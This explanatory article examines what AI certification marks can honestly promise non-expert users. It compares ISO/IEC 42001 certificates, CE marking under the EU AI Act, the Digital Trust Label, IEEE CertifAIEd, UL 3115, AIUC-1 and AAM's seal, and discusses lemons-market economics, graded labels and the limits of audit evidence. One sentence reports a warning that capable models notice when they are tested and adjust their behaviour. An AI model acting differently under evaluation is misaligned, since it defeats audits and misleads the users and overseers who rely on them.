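# What an AI certification mark can honestly promise to non-expert users

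## What a certification mark is and which AI products carry one

A certification mark is a sign, usually a small logo, showing that someone other than the maker has checked a product, service or organisation and found that it meets stated criteria. Shoppers see such marks on electrical plugs, organic vegetables and kosher food. In the past few years, similar marks have appeared on artificial intelligence (AI) products and on the websites of companies that use such products, under names such as "Digital Trust Label", "AI Agent Trustmark" and "Ethical AI Certified".

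Most people who see a certification mark on an AI product cannot judge the system's technical quality and will not read the examination behind the mark. What the mark can truthfully promise them is disputed. Some want a broad mark certifying that a system is trustworthy. Others would limit a mark to what an examiner checked, and still others would keep such marks out of public view. The dispute is hard to follow without some knowledge of how certification works and what current AI marks cover, which is often less than their names suggest.

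### From a standard to a logo

Every certification mark is based on a standard, a written list of requirements precise enough for an examiner to check whether they are met. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Several AI marks are based on standards written by private companies.

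An organisation that wants a mark applies to a certifier, the body that decides whether to award, keep or withdraw it. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. The certifier bases its decision on an audit, in which auditors read documents, interview staff, watch procedures being carried out and, for some marks, test the product. The auditors do not normally make the decision. At the accounting firm KPMG, the head of the certification body decides, based on the audit team's report and recommendation. This separation is sensible because auditors who have spent weeks with a client may find it awkward to turn that client down.

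Certifiers also need to be checked. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial, and in the United States the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) grants it. It is generally voluntary and covers one kind of certification at a time. ANSI (2022), the American standards institute that owns the board, announced that ANAB had accredited the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), a non-profit media auditor, to certify news outlets against a standard for ethics and trustworthiness in journalism. AAM now also awards an AI seal. The 2022 accreditation does not cover that seal, though a reader who had heard that AAM was "accredited" could easily assume it does.

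Certifiers of AI management systems have had their own standard since July 2025, about a year and a half after the publication of the standard they audit against. According to iTeh's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The British standards body BSI presented it as a way for companies to find accredited auditors with comparable skills and sufficient rigour. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, lists those skills as AI technology, auditing, ethics, law and knowledge of the client's industry. The standard also gives the UK a framework for accrediting its certifiers.

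After certification, auditors return for surveillance audits, at least once a year in KPMG's case. They look at areas chosen in advance: the client's internal audits, its management reviews and changes to the system. If the client falls short, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. The client needs a new audit to renew the certificate when it expires.

LGAI Technological Center (2026), a certifier in Bellaterra, Spain, issued a certificate on 7 August 2026 to Qualifyze, a company that sells audit-management services. It attests that the company's AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is valid until 6 August 2029, provided the company keeps to its contract with the certifier, and includes an invitation to check its current status. The scope text, which sets out what the certificate covers, is a single sentence that names no AI system. It describes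 an "Information Security Management System", which is the subject of a different standard (ISO/IEC 27001), perhaps because someone copied the wording from a related certificate. It also refers to a "statement of applicability", the list of controls that the company has chosen to apply, which companies often treat as confidential. Even a reader who looks up the certificate behind the logo does not learn which AI the company runs or how well it works.

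### The maker's word and the outsider's

Some official-looking marks involve no outsider, because a maker can examine its own product and declare that it conforms. ISO calls this a "declaration" and reserves "certification" for attestation by a third party independent of both maker and buyer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists developers, firms that deploy AI and third parties among those who can provide assurance about an AI system. It counts more than 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market in 2024, of which a relatively small portion are third-party firms.

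The CE mark, which appears on toys, chargers and medical devices across the European Union, is where the difference between a maker's own claim and an outside assessment matters most for the public. In most product categories, the mark is the maker's own statement that the product meets EU law, though many shoppers think it shows the product passed a test. The EU AI Act of 2024 extends the mark to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score credit or work as safety parts in regulated products. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider follows an internal control procedure: it checks its own documentation and quality management against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the mark. An outside examiner, called a notified body, assesses some biometric systems and AI inside products that already require such an assessment, such as many medical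 devices. The examiner's identification number then appears beside the letters CE. This number is the only visible sign of an outside assessment, and hardly any shoppers know to look for it.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, which led to the 2026 amendments, moved the latest dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A CE mark on a talking toy or a smart speaker in late 2026 therefore most probably covers only compliance with older laws on toys, radio equipment or electrical safety, and not the AI inside.

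### What the certificate is about

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A management-system certificate, like the one from LGAI Technological Center, covers how an organisation runs its work. Auditors check whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects errors, but they do not measure any one system's error rate, so a certified company can still release a poor product. A process certificate covers how people make something. For organic food, for example, the inspector looks at the farming and does not need to analyse each carrot. A product certificate covers a particular version of a product for a particular use, and only this type can directly cover how an AI system performs.

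IEEE, the engineers' professional body, runs an AI ethics programme called CertifAIEd, which has separate credentials for products and for people who pass an exam. Graduates of its master class for assessors can also license an "Assessed by" logo. All three carry the same brand, so "IEEE CertifAIEd" on a company's website might refer to an employee or to the product.

### What trademark law asks of the owner

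A certification mark is also a legal category. Unusually, the owner does not use the mark on its own goods but licenses it to others who meet its standard. In the United States, the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, provides four grounds for cancelling the registration: the owner fails to control how others use the mark, produces or markets the goods or services that bear it, lets people use it for some purpose other than certifying, or discriminates by refusing to certify someone who meets the standard.

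EU law is similar. Since October 2017, a body has been able to register an EU certification mark as long as it does not supply the kind of goods or services it certifies. It must also file regulations stating which characteristics the mark certifies, how the body tests them and supervises use of the mark, and the penalties for misuse.

An AI developer therefore could not own a registered certification mark for its own class of product. The owner of a mark must also certify any applicant that meets the standard, even one it dislikes for other reasons, so the mark cannot be a judgement on the applicant's general character unless the standard includes one. The law is much less demanding about the standard itself, because trademark offices ask to see the rules but do not judge whether they are strict enough to protect anybody. The issuer of an AI seal also does not have to register it as a certification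 mark. A firm can license an ordinary logo under contract instead, and the public will see no difference.

### The AI marks of late 2026

The oldest consumer-facing AI mark is the Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative, a Geneva foundation, launched in January 2022 for digital services, whether or not they use AI. Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label* offers consumers assurance "of the trustworthiness of the digital service they consume". The label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. *Digital Trust Label Certification*, from the label's current owner, SGS, lists 35 criteria, but Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024), the version in force from June 2024, lists 43, and the logo alone does not show which list an auditor used. The list grew because the foundation's experts added requirements with generative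 AI in mind. One new criterion requires the provider to tell users where the AI might be unreliable, and an amended one rules out interfaces that encourage over-reliance.

The label is valid for three years, but accounts differ on the checks made during that time. The association digitalswitzerland, which initiated the foundation, mentions two quality checks. The label's manager told journalists that they fall after the second and third years, according to Daily Excelsior's *Swiss foundation offers trust label amid growing digital embrace*, which also put the price at 22,000 to 45,000 Swiss francs. SGS, a large Swiss testing and certification company, does not mention the checks in its current description of the label. An outside auditor used to report to the foundation, whose own committee then made a second check before any award. In January 2025 the foundation handed the label to SGS,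 its long-standing auditor, as SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) announced. SGS now both owns the scheme and audits for it. A panel of experts still reviews the findings, but SGS does not specify whether its members come from outside the company.

IEEE's product certificate covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, but not accuracy. Assessors authorised by IEEE examine the system, and the applicant then receives the mark, which IEEE promotes as "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". IEEE gives no period of validity on its programme page, which matters because an AI product may change every few weeks.

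UL Solutions, the American safety company whose mark appears on many electrical goods, began offering an AI certificate in late 2025. Its criteria, UL 3115, are an "Outline of Investigation", UL Solutions' term for a set of its own requirements for new technologies that lack an established UL standard. The evaluation covers technical issues (robustness, risk management), ethical issues (bias, privacy) and governance. It starts by defining the product's intended use and the AI functions to examine, and includes a review of design and testing evidence. If the findings allow, the product receives what UL Solutions' page *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* calls the "UL Mark for AI Safety". The page does not specify how much testing UL does itself or how long the certification is valid.

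The first two UL certificates went to an energy management system for data centres from Qcells and a smart-building platform from Omniconn. UL Solutions (2026) announced in March that the certificates confirmed "trustworthy performance in mission-critical environments". The Qcells certificate covers one component, an optimisation agent that forecasts energy demand and advises human operators. UL Solutions says its marks can include modules with a word such as "safety", "security" or "performance", a code for the country whose standards applied, and a file number. These details are a start towards a scope statement, which tells a reader what the certifier certified, for which use and until when.

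AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks, such as handling a refund, as well as answering questions. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wrote it. Most of the public detail comes from firms that sell the audits or hold the certificate. They agree on the mechanics, but what they say about quality deserves some caution. *What is AIUC-1*, by ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, describes 51 requirements in six groups, whose detail varies with what the agent can do. Testers also run thousands of simulated attacks on the agent. The audit firm Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks. It begins with a choice of which agents to examine, usually the riskiest, so a certified company may run other agents that nobody has assessed.

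According to the audit firm Sensiba, AIUC's own team first assesses the applicant's gaps, an accredited auditor then reports to AIUC, and AIUC issues the certificate. The same company therefore writes the standard, assesses the gaps and decides on certification, with an outside audit in between. AIUC-1 has the strictest timing requirements of these marks. The certificate is valid for twelve months and requires technical tests at least every three months to stay valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents.

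The mark got its public name in July 2026, when *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that certified companies could add an "AIUC-1 AI Agent Trustmark" to their entries in a registry that corporate buyers consult. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* markets the certificate as a way to help show that agents are safe, secure and reliable enough for enterprise use. In October, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants partnered with AIUC on a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk in AI systems and agents.

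All of this is meant for companies that buy software, not for the person asking a certified customer-service bot about a lost parcel. But nothing stops a company from showing that person the badge in the chat window.

The remaining scheme, AAM's Ethical AI Certification, is for publishers and covers how they use AI. In October 2026, ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* announced an international partnership on the certification between AAM and the British auditing body ABC. The stated aim is to give consumers, advertisers and regulators more confidence in how AI is used.

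| Mark | Object of the examination | Examiner | Period | Words for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management system for AI | A certification body, accredited or not | Usually three years, with yearly checks | Conformity with ISO/IEC 42001:2023, plus a scope text |
| CE marking under the EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system, against the Act's requirements | Mostly the provider itself; a notified body in some cases | No fixed term for a provider's own declaration; at most four or five years for a notified body's certificate | "CE", with a number if a notified body took part |
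| Digital Trust Label | A digital service, against 35 criteria (SGS) or 43 (2024 catalogue), in four groups | SGS, then an expert panel | Three years; two interim checks according to digitalswitzerland | "Digital Trust Label" |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, product | Transparency, accountability, bias and privacy of an AI system | Assessors authorised by IEEE | None stated | "Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI" |
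| UL Mark for AI Safety | An AI-based product: technical, ethical and governance aspects | UL Solutions | None stated | "UL Mark for AI Safety" |
| AIUC-1 | Selected AI agents, against 51 requirements in six groups, with simulated attacks | An accredited auditor; AIUC issues the certificate | Twelve months, with tests every three months | "AIUC-1 AI Agent Trustmark" |
| AAM Ethical AI Certification | A media company's AI policies and practices | AAM; ABC is its partner since October 2026 | Yearly review | "AAM Ethical AI Certified" |

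### One seal, from application to logo

On 9 September 2026, *Editor & Publisher*, an American magazine about the news business, became the first publisher to earn AAM's seal. Its certification process shows how much work, and what kind, earning such a seal can involve.

The process opens with a launch meeting, where the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) explains its framework and goes through a checklist with the applicant. The publisher fills in the checklist and sends supporting documents. AAM says its staff also interview subject experts at the publisher and watch demonstrations of its processes, by video call. They then compare this evidence with eight "pillars", which the *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide* breaks down into controls. AAM reads the AI policy and confirms that the publisher reviews it every year. It checks that a general disclosure about AI use is available outside any paywall,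 and confirms who the "AI Disclosure Lead" is and where that person sits in the organisation chart. It also reviews staff training, risk management and licences for the material that AI tools draw on. The bias control applies only to publishers that train or modify AI models, and the privacy control only to those that let AI touch consumer data.

AAM also samples AI-generated content to check whether the publisher has labelled it where the rules require. These "made by AI" labels differ from a certification mark because they identify the source of a text or image but do not show that anybody has checked it.

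If AAM finds gaps, it lists them, advises on how to close them and allows a reasonable time to do so. *Editor & Publisher* made refinements during its certification. *Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification* (Alliance for Audited Media, 2026) quotes the magazine's editor-in-chief, Gretchen Peck, on the value of "looking beyond what our policies said on paper". After any repairs, AAM issues a management report, a certification letter and the seal, which the publisher may use on its website and promotional material. AAM also adds the company to a public list. The list names only companies that pass, so outsiders cannot tell how many fail.

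No control in the framework sets an error rate for AI-assisted articles or tests whether they are true. Mike Blinder, the publisher of *Editor & Publisher*, accurately said that readers get verification that policies and procedures are in place to guide responsible AI use. The seal reads only "Ethical AI Certified". The magazine must pass a yearly review to keep it. AAM's guide does not describe how AAM would withdraw the seal.

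## The case for a seal that says "trustworthy"

A woman applies for a job online, and the employer's AI system sorts her CV into a pile that nobody reads. She did not choose the system and may not know it exists. If someone sent her the audit report, she would probably not understand much of it. Defenders of a broad seal think people in her position need a short sign from someone who can judge the system for them.

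*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) explains why in most detail. Theories of trust in technology usually describe a person who forms a view of a system's abilities, decides whether to accept the risk, and then acts. Knowles and Richards point out that a member of the public gets stuck at every step because she lacks the expertise to form the view, does not know what the risks are, and often has no choice to make. There are also too many AI systems in daily life for her to judge them one by one.

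Patients trust doctors they have never met because medical schools, licensing boards and courts stand behind them. AI needs similar backing, which Knowles and Richards call "the sanction of authority provided by suitably expert auditors". They doubt that more information could replace it, because they see little reason to think the public could interpret AI documentation, even as a "nutrition label". They also suspect that explaining a system's inner workings to the public lowers trust, because it implies that people ought to be checking for themselves.

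On this account, the certifier judges the system and the user relies on that judgment. This is also the best argument for a broad word like "trustworthy". The job applicant wants to know whether the system will treat her properly. If the seal only listed what the auditors checked, she would have to judge for herself whether the list covered enough.

Doctors need a licence to practise legally, but companies can usually sell AI without a seal, so a missing seal may only mean that the maker never applied. Knowles and Richards want regulators who can take harmful systems out of use and do so publicly. They think displaying a certificate helps if it is backed by a genuine audit, but they list having many self-certifications among the things that damage trust. Their argument therefore supports a strong public authority more directly than it supports a voluntary logo.

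### How hidden quality ruins a market

Even a careful buyer can't see some qualities of an AI system. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) separates these into two groups. "Credence attributes" show up only over many observations. One rejected applicant cannot tell whether a hiring tool is biased, but someone with ten thousand of its decisions might. "Potemkin attributes", such as how thoroughly the company tested the tool before release, can't be seen from outside no matter how long someone watches. A certifier can collect the ten thousand decisions and ask to see the test records.

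The company could publish all this itself, but it has good reasons not to. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that keeps quiet faces no such exposure. A certifier can read the documents in confidence and publish only the verdict.

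George Akerlof's classic economics paper *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) examines what happens to a market where buyers cannot see quality, with used cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a car that turns out to be bad). The argument applies fairly easily to AI products.

Suppose a good AI tutoring app is worth $20 a month to a family and a bad one $5, and half the apps on sale are bad. Parents cannot tell them apart, so the most they will sensibly pay for any app is the average, $12.50. If a good app costs $14 a month to provide and a bad one $3, the makers of good apps lose $1.50 on every customer while the makers of bad ones earn $9.50. Some makers of good apps leave the market, and others lower their quality. The share of bad apps rises, parents expect less, and the price falls towards $5. In the end, parents who would have paid $20 for a good app don't get one, even though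 makers could have provided it for $14.

If a certifier gives a seal to good apps and refuses bad ones, parents will pay up to $20 for a sealed app and $5 for an unsealed one. Good makers can then cover their costs, provided the certificate costs less than $6 per customer a month. Parents do not need to learn anything about AI, and bad makers have a reason to improve.

Many consumer AI products are free, so their price cannot fall when users can't tell careful makers from careless ones. But a careful maker still pays for testing and gets no extra users for it, so it is still under pressure to test less. Investors seem to have trouble judging AI risks too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to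 assess the risks as good.

The market argument also doesn't cover the job applicant, who buys nothing and so cannot reward a better system by paying more for it. Knowles and Richards themselves argue that public distrust of AI will not discipline companies through the market, because members of the public are mostly subject to AI systems rather than buyers of them. A seal would help the applicant only if the employer cares about it or a law makes the employer care.

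### A simulated market for AI

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied how people behaved in a small experimental market for AI systems. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a photographed patch of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence.

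Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and these lemons were worse than most bad products. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy score. One lemon in three had a high score, much as a real product can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. A last group, facing nine lemons, also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, which exposed every lemon. This group had 30 people and each of the other six had 50.

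Erlei and colleagues compared these choices with those of a Bayesian buyer, who revises the odds correctly as evidence comes in and picks whatever pays best on average. The six-lemon market shows why the label matters to such a buyer. The researchers assumed that people answering for themselves would be right 55% of the time, which is worth 16.5 coins a round. A good system is worth 27 coins and a lemon 4.5, so delegating to a system picked blindly is worth 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, and the buyer should do the work herself. With accuracy scores visible, she can ignore the four low-scoring lemons. Four of the remaining six systems are good, so picking one of the six is worth 19.5 coins, and she should delegate. With nine lemons, only one of the four high-scoring systems is good, so she should stay out of the market even with the label.

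The table shows how often participants who delegated ended up with a lemon. The last column gives the rate for someone who picked at random among the high scorers.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy shown | Random pick among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

People who saw only names did about as well as chance and learned little over 30 rounds, even though they found out after each one whether the answer was right. They guessed too many lemons when there were few and too few when there were many. This supports the premise that experience is a poor substitute for a signal.

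The accuracy score helped a good deal. Participants earned about 36 more coins per ten-round task in the three-lemon market and 24 more in the six-lemon market, or roughly one extra correct answer in ten. In the nine-lemon market the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Erlei and colleagues judge participants' choices to be 15 percentage points worse than optimal with six lemons and 55 points worse with nine. That looks too harsh, because the figures fit a benchmark that counts the misleading lemons as a share of all ten systems, including those no sensible buyer would choose. Measured against the last column of the table, participants in the six-lemon market gained nearly as much as the label allowed.

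The score changed which systems people picked, but it did not make them delegate more often. Even the group that could spot a good system with certainty delegated only 57.7% of its decisions, and so missed about a fifth of its possible earnings. That group still earned 91 more coins per task than people who saw only names, and just 7.7% of its picks were lemons. These results are a little discouraging for companies that hope a seal will bring reluctant users to AI, but they are mostly good news for users, since a seal is meant to help them choose better.

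The experiment tested labels under easier conditions than they face in the real world. The scores were free and truthful, and participants could know that one lemon in three would have a high score, whereas real certifiers do not usually publish the rate at which bad products get through. Prices were fixed and no seller could enter or leave, so the study tested whether a signal helps people choose but not whether good makers then survive. Participants also saw a numerical accuracy score, which is much easier to interpret than the word "trustworthy".

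### A certificate for results

The most developed recent proposal for a broad certificate comes from Papakonstantinou and colleagues, in a paper the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026. They distinguish "responsible AI", which is about how a company works, from "trustworthy AI", which is about what the system does to people once it is in use. They illustrate the difference with buying a car. Buyers rely on tests the car had to pass, not on the dealer's word that the factory follows good practices, and somebody keeps track of accidents after the model reaches the road.

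Existing schemes fall short of this standard. None of the ten that the team scored, from the EU AI Act to companies' own toolkits, requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, did well on assurance but got the lowest mark for both impact and signalling to the market. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label got the top mark for signalling.

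The proposed certificate would cover the deployed system and the people and procedures around it, and assessment would continue after release. Assessors would look for good results as well as the absence of harm. For a high tier, a medical chatbot might need evidence that patients got care sooner. Assessors would need to be free of conflicts of interest with the AI industry, and someone would have to check periodically that different certifiers reach the same verdict on similar products. The results would be comparable, so buyers could rank systems.

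The proposal borrows its tiers from LEED, the American rating system for green buildings, which has four levels and lets a building earn one without excelling at everything. The lowest AI tier would use evidence that careful companies already produce, such as safety evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger proof of results. The proposal's model for how the certificate could spread is SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data. No law made SOC 2 compulsory, but suppliers had little choice once corporate buyers began to insist on it.

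Some lawmakers have similar ideas. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a bill creating a pilot programme for "Independent Verification Organizations", which would assess AI systems against the state's safety goals. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a paper on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, describes a voluntary version in which verification lets the safest systems outcompete the others.

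Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the complaint that companies lack the necessary measurements by saying that most of the evidence exists and only needs standardising and checking. This seems at odds with their earlier warning that capable models increasingly notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. If so, the lowest tier rests on the kind of evidence they trust least. They also concede that there is no mature, widely adopted way to measure AI's benefits. So for now, a company could earn the certificate mostly by showing that it avoids harm, which falls short of their own definition of trustworthy. Because buyers may care more about price and convenience than about any certificate, they propose writing it into procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks, where professionals would be the ones reading it.

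### Grades instead of a pass

Some advocates want to go further than tiers, with something like the European energy label, which ranks fridges and washing machines by letter and colour, or the Nutri-Score, which does the same for food. They object that a yes-or-no mark treats a product that barely passed the same as one that far exceeded the standard, so it doesn't help a shopper choose between two sealed products, and a maker who has passed has no reason to improve. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe the second effect as a floor that turns into a ceiling.

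Grades change behaviour in other fields. Erlei and colleagues review studies in which hygiene grades led restaurants to improve and customers to switch to cleaner ones. They also mention public report cards for healthcare providers, which influenced patients' choices but gave providers a reason to avoid patients likely to lower their scores. An AI developer with a grade to protect could similarly steer its chatbot away from difficult questions it ought to try to answer.

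*AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that already grades AI systems. It measures the share of a system's answers that break safety rules and converts that share into one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Each system gets a grade for every type of hazard and one overall. "Excellent" requires at most one unsafe answer in a thousand. A lay reader would be unlikely to guess that "Good" means the system gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a reference AI system. The overall grade pools the answers from all hazards, so it can hide a bad result on one of them.

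An alternative is to drop the overall grade and show the separate results. *Position* (2026) largely takes this approach with an "AI Risk Manifest", a signed data file listing a system's intended use, its risk tier and its results for fairness, performance, energy and privacy. Its worked example is a tool that screens CVs. Computers and regulators could exchange such files easily, but an applicant screened by the tool would need someone to summarize the file for her, which would raise the question of an overall verdict again.

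Energy use looks closest to getting an official graded label. The European Commission has consulted on how to measure AI's energy use, partly to help design a possible AI energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The energy-industry outlet Enlit reports that the Commission has also proposed a colour-coded rating for data centres. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) found no standard energy label in common use for AI, and no evidence yet on whether such labels work.

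*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) examines how people react to a graded AI label. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, working from Germany's Lamarr Institute, a machine-learning research centre, interviewed 16 practitioners and showed them prototype labels for two image-recognition models. Each label had a large letter for the overall score and four coloured icons for electricity use, accuracy, speed and robustness to corrupted images.

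Most interviewees liked the labels. One said they were reminded of shopping for a washing machine, and another said the label would save a lot of time. Several thought it could help them explain choices to customers and managers. What a label displays also affects what its readers care about. Interviewees had hardly mentioned energy use when they described what they wanted from AI, but once they saw the label, they began to weigh energy use against accuracy.

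Participants in the same interviews were surprisingly confused, given that they work with AI. One took "robustness" to mean "that the model hallucinates very little", which has nothing to do with image recognition. Some did not notice that the icons were coloured until they saw the second label. Another asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" Several wanted to know how the overall letter was determined.

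The model rated A named the right object in 63% of test images, while the model rated C managed 81% and also coped better with corrupted images. The first model got its A because it used a little over a third as much power as the other and ran nearly twice as fast. This may be a sensible ranking for a company that processes millions of images, but somebody who wants the right answer would do better with the C. On the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* page, the caption to the A-rated label describes it as promoting "sustainable and trustworthy AI".

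Fischer and colleagues suggest letting users set the weights themselves, and their interviewees liked the idea. This makes sense for an engineer choosing a model, but with a public mark the same product would carry an A for one person and a C for another, and non-experts would again have to decide which qualities matter. The interviewees disagreed on who should issue the labels. Many wanted a central, independent authority but struggled to name one, and nearly half worried about bias, including bribery.

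These reactions come from people who answered a call about AI labelling. Five were former colleagues of the research team, and only one rated himself a beginner. Nobody without any understanding of AI applied. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about the general public, though the public seems unlikely to find the icons easier.

### What the seal has to get right

The first requirement is that the seal tracks real quality, and how closely it must do so depends on how many apps are bad. In the tutoring example, good makers survive only if parents will pay $14 for a sealed app, which they will if at least six in ten sealed apps are good. The certifier can meet that threshold while wrongly passing up to two-thirds of bad apps when half of all apps are bad, but only about one in fourteen when nine in ten are bad. (This assumes that bad makers apply as readily as good ones, which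 they will if the certifier has a reputation for leniency.) Nobody knows how many AI tutoring apps are bad, so it is hard to say how strict a certifier would have to be.

Cihon and colleagues describe two ways a certificate can fail to reflect quality. In "symbol-substance decoupling", certified products do not meet the criteria. To prevent this, they recommend repeated assessments by outsiders who gather their own evidence, and heavy penalties for failing. In "means-ends decoupling", the products meet the criteria, but the criteria do not achieve the certificate's purpose. This is the greater danger for a seal that says "trustworthy", because the word covers much more than any list of criteria can. Evidence from other fields is somewhat encouraging. Studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have the required practices,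 and that companies with those practices improved their environmental performance. But well-run companies may also be the ones that seek certificates, so certification may explain only part of these results.

The second requirement is that people understand the seal correctly. IEEE's mark for "ethical and trustworthy AI" does not cover accuracy, so a user who thinks "trustworthy" means the answers are right will be misled even if the audit was perfect. The parents in the tutoring example knew what the seal stood for, and the participants in the simulated market had a tutorial and had to pass a comprehension check. Users of a real AI product get no such preparation, so the case for the broad seal needs evidence that they would still take "trustworthy" to mean roughly what the certifier found.

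## The case for a mark that states only what was checked

A certifier who fears that users will read too much into "trustworthy" can instead print what the auditors found. Supporters of narrow marks think honesty requires this, because the certifier knows what the audit established and can only guess at the rest. They think a certifier may claim less than the audit supports, but not more.

Applying that rule takes some care, because companies make different promises about AI products and each needs its own evidence. The table lists five such promises for an imaginary maths-tutoring app, starting with the one that offers the least to the family using it.

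| Promise | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The maker follows a documented process | "The maker has a written procedure for correcting errors in its AI. An outside auditor confirmed in May 2026 that staff follow it." | Policies, records, staff interviews, and a sample of errors traced from complaint to repair |
| This version passed these tests on this date | "Version 4.2 answered 96% of 1,000 school maths questions correctly on 3 November 2026." | The questions, the answers, the marking, and proof that the tested version is the one on sale |
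| Checking continues | "An outside auditor repeats the test every month. We remove this badge if the score falls below 95%." | Dated results, a log of changes to the app, and a certifier able to remove the badge |
| It will perform at a stated level in your use | "At least 95 in 100 answers to your child's maths questions will be right." | Results from similar children asking their own questions, and grounds for expecting little to change |
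| If it fails, you will get compensation | "If the app gives your child a wrong answer, we will refund that month's subscription." | A binding contract, the money to honour it, and a working claims procedure |

### What an auditor can know

An auditor can learn a fair amount about a process by reading the error-correction procedure, asking staff how they use it, and following twenty complaints from the first email to the repair. Like a management-system certificate, these checks don't measure how often the app is wrong. The available guides seldom help auditors with this. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few existing resources for evaluating AI address both how people build and deploy a system and the outcomes it produces.

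A test measures performance directly, and a certifier can calculate its margin of error. If the app gets 960 of 1,000 questions right, and the questions are a random sample of school maths, its true accuracy on school maths is probably between about 95% and 97%. Rare failures are harder to measure. Suppose the auditors also try 300 times to get an abusive answer out of the app and never succeed. An app that gave abusive answers 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049), so the auditors can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%. Over a million questions, that could mean almost ten thousand abusive answers. The certifier can truthfully print "no abusive answers in 300 attempts", but not "never abusive".

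Even a perfectly run test does not support a promise to a particular child. Suppose 90% of the test questions were algebra, where the app scores 98%, and the rest were geometry, where it scores 78%. The overall score is 96%, but a girl who uses the app only for her geometry homework gets a wrong answer more than one time in five. To promise her 95% accuracy, the certifier would need results from pupils like her. Even then, the promise would be partly a forecast, as any performance promise is, because it would assume that next term's questions will resemble last term's.

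The 96% also applies only to version 4.2 with the settings it had on 3 November. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of outside audits for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI. They note that even if the underlying model stays the same, the company can rewrite the hidden instructions it gives the model, relax a filter, connect a new tool, or send some questions to a different model. They call such changes "configuration drift" and warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

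A certifier who promises continuing checks therefore has to keep up with changes to the product. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews of how a company governs its AI, another review after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. AIUC-1 requires AI agents to be tested at least every three months. If the tutoring app changes every week and the auditor tests it only that often, families will use about twelve untested versions for every tested one. The maker could not honestly advertise the yearly audits for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as checks on the app.

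Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to become invalid automatically when one of them changes. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

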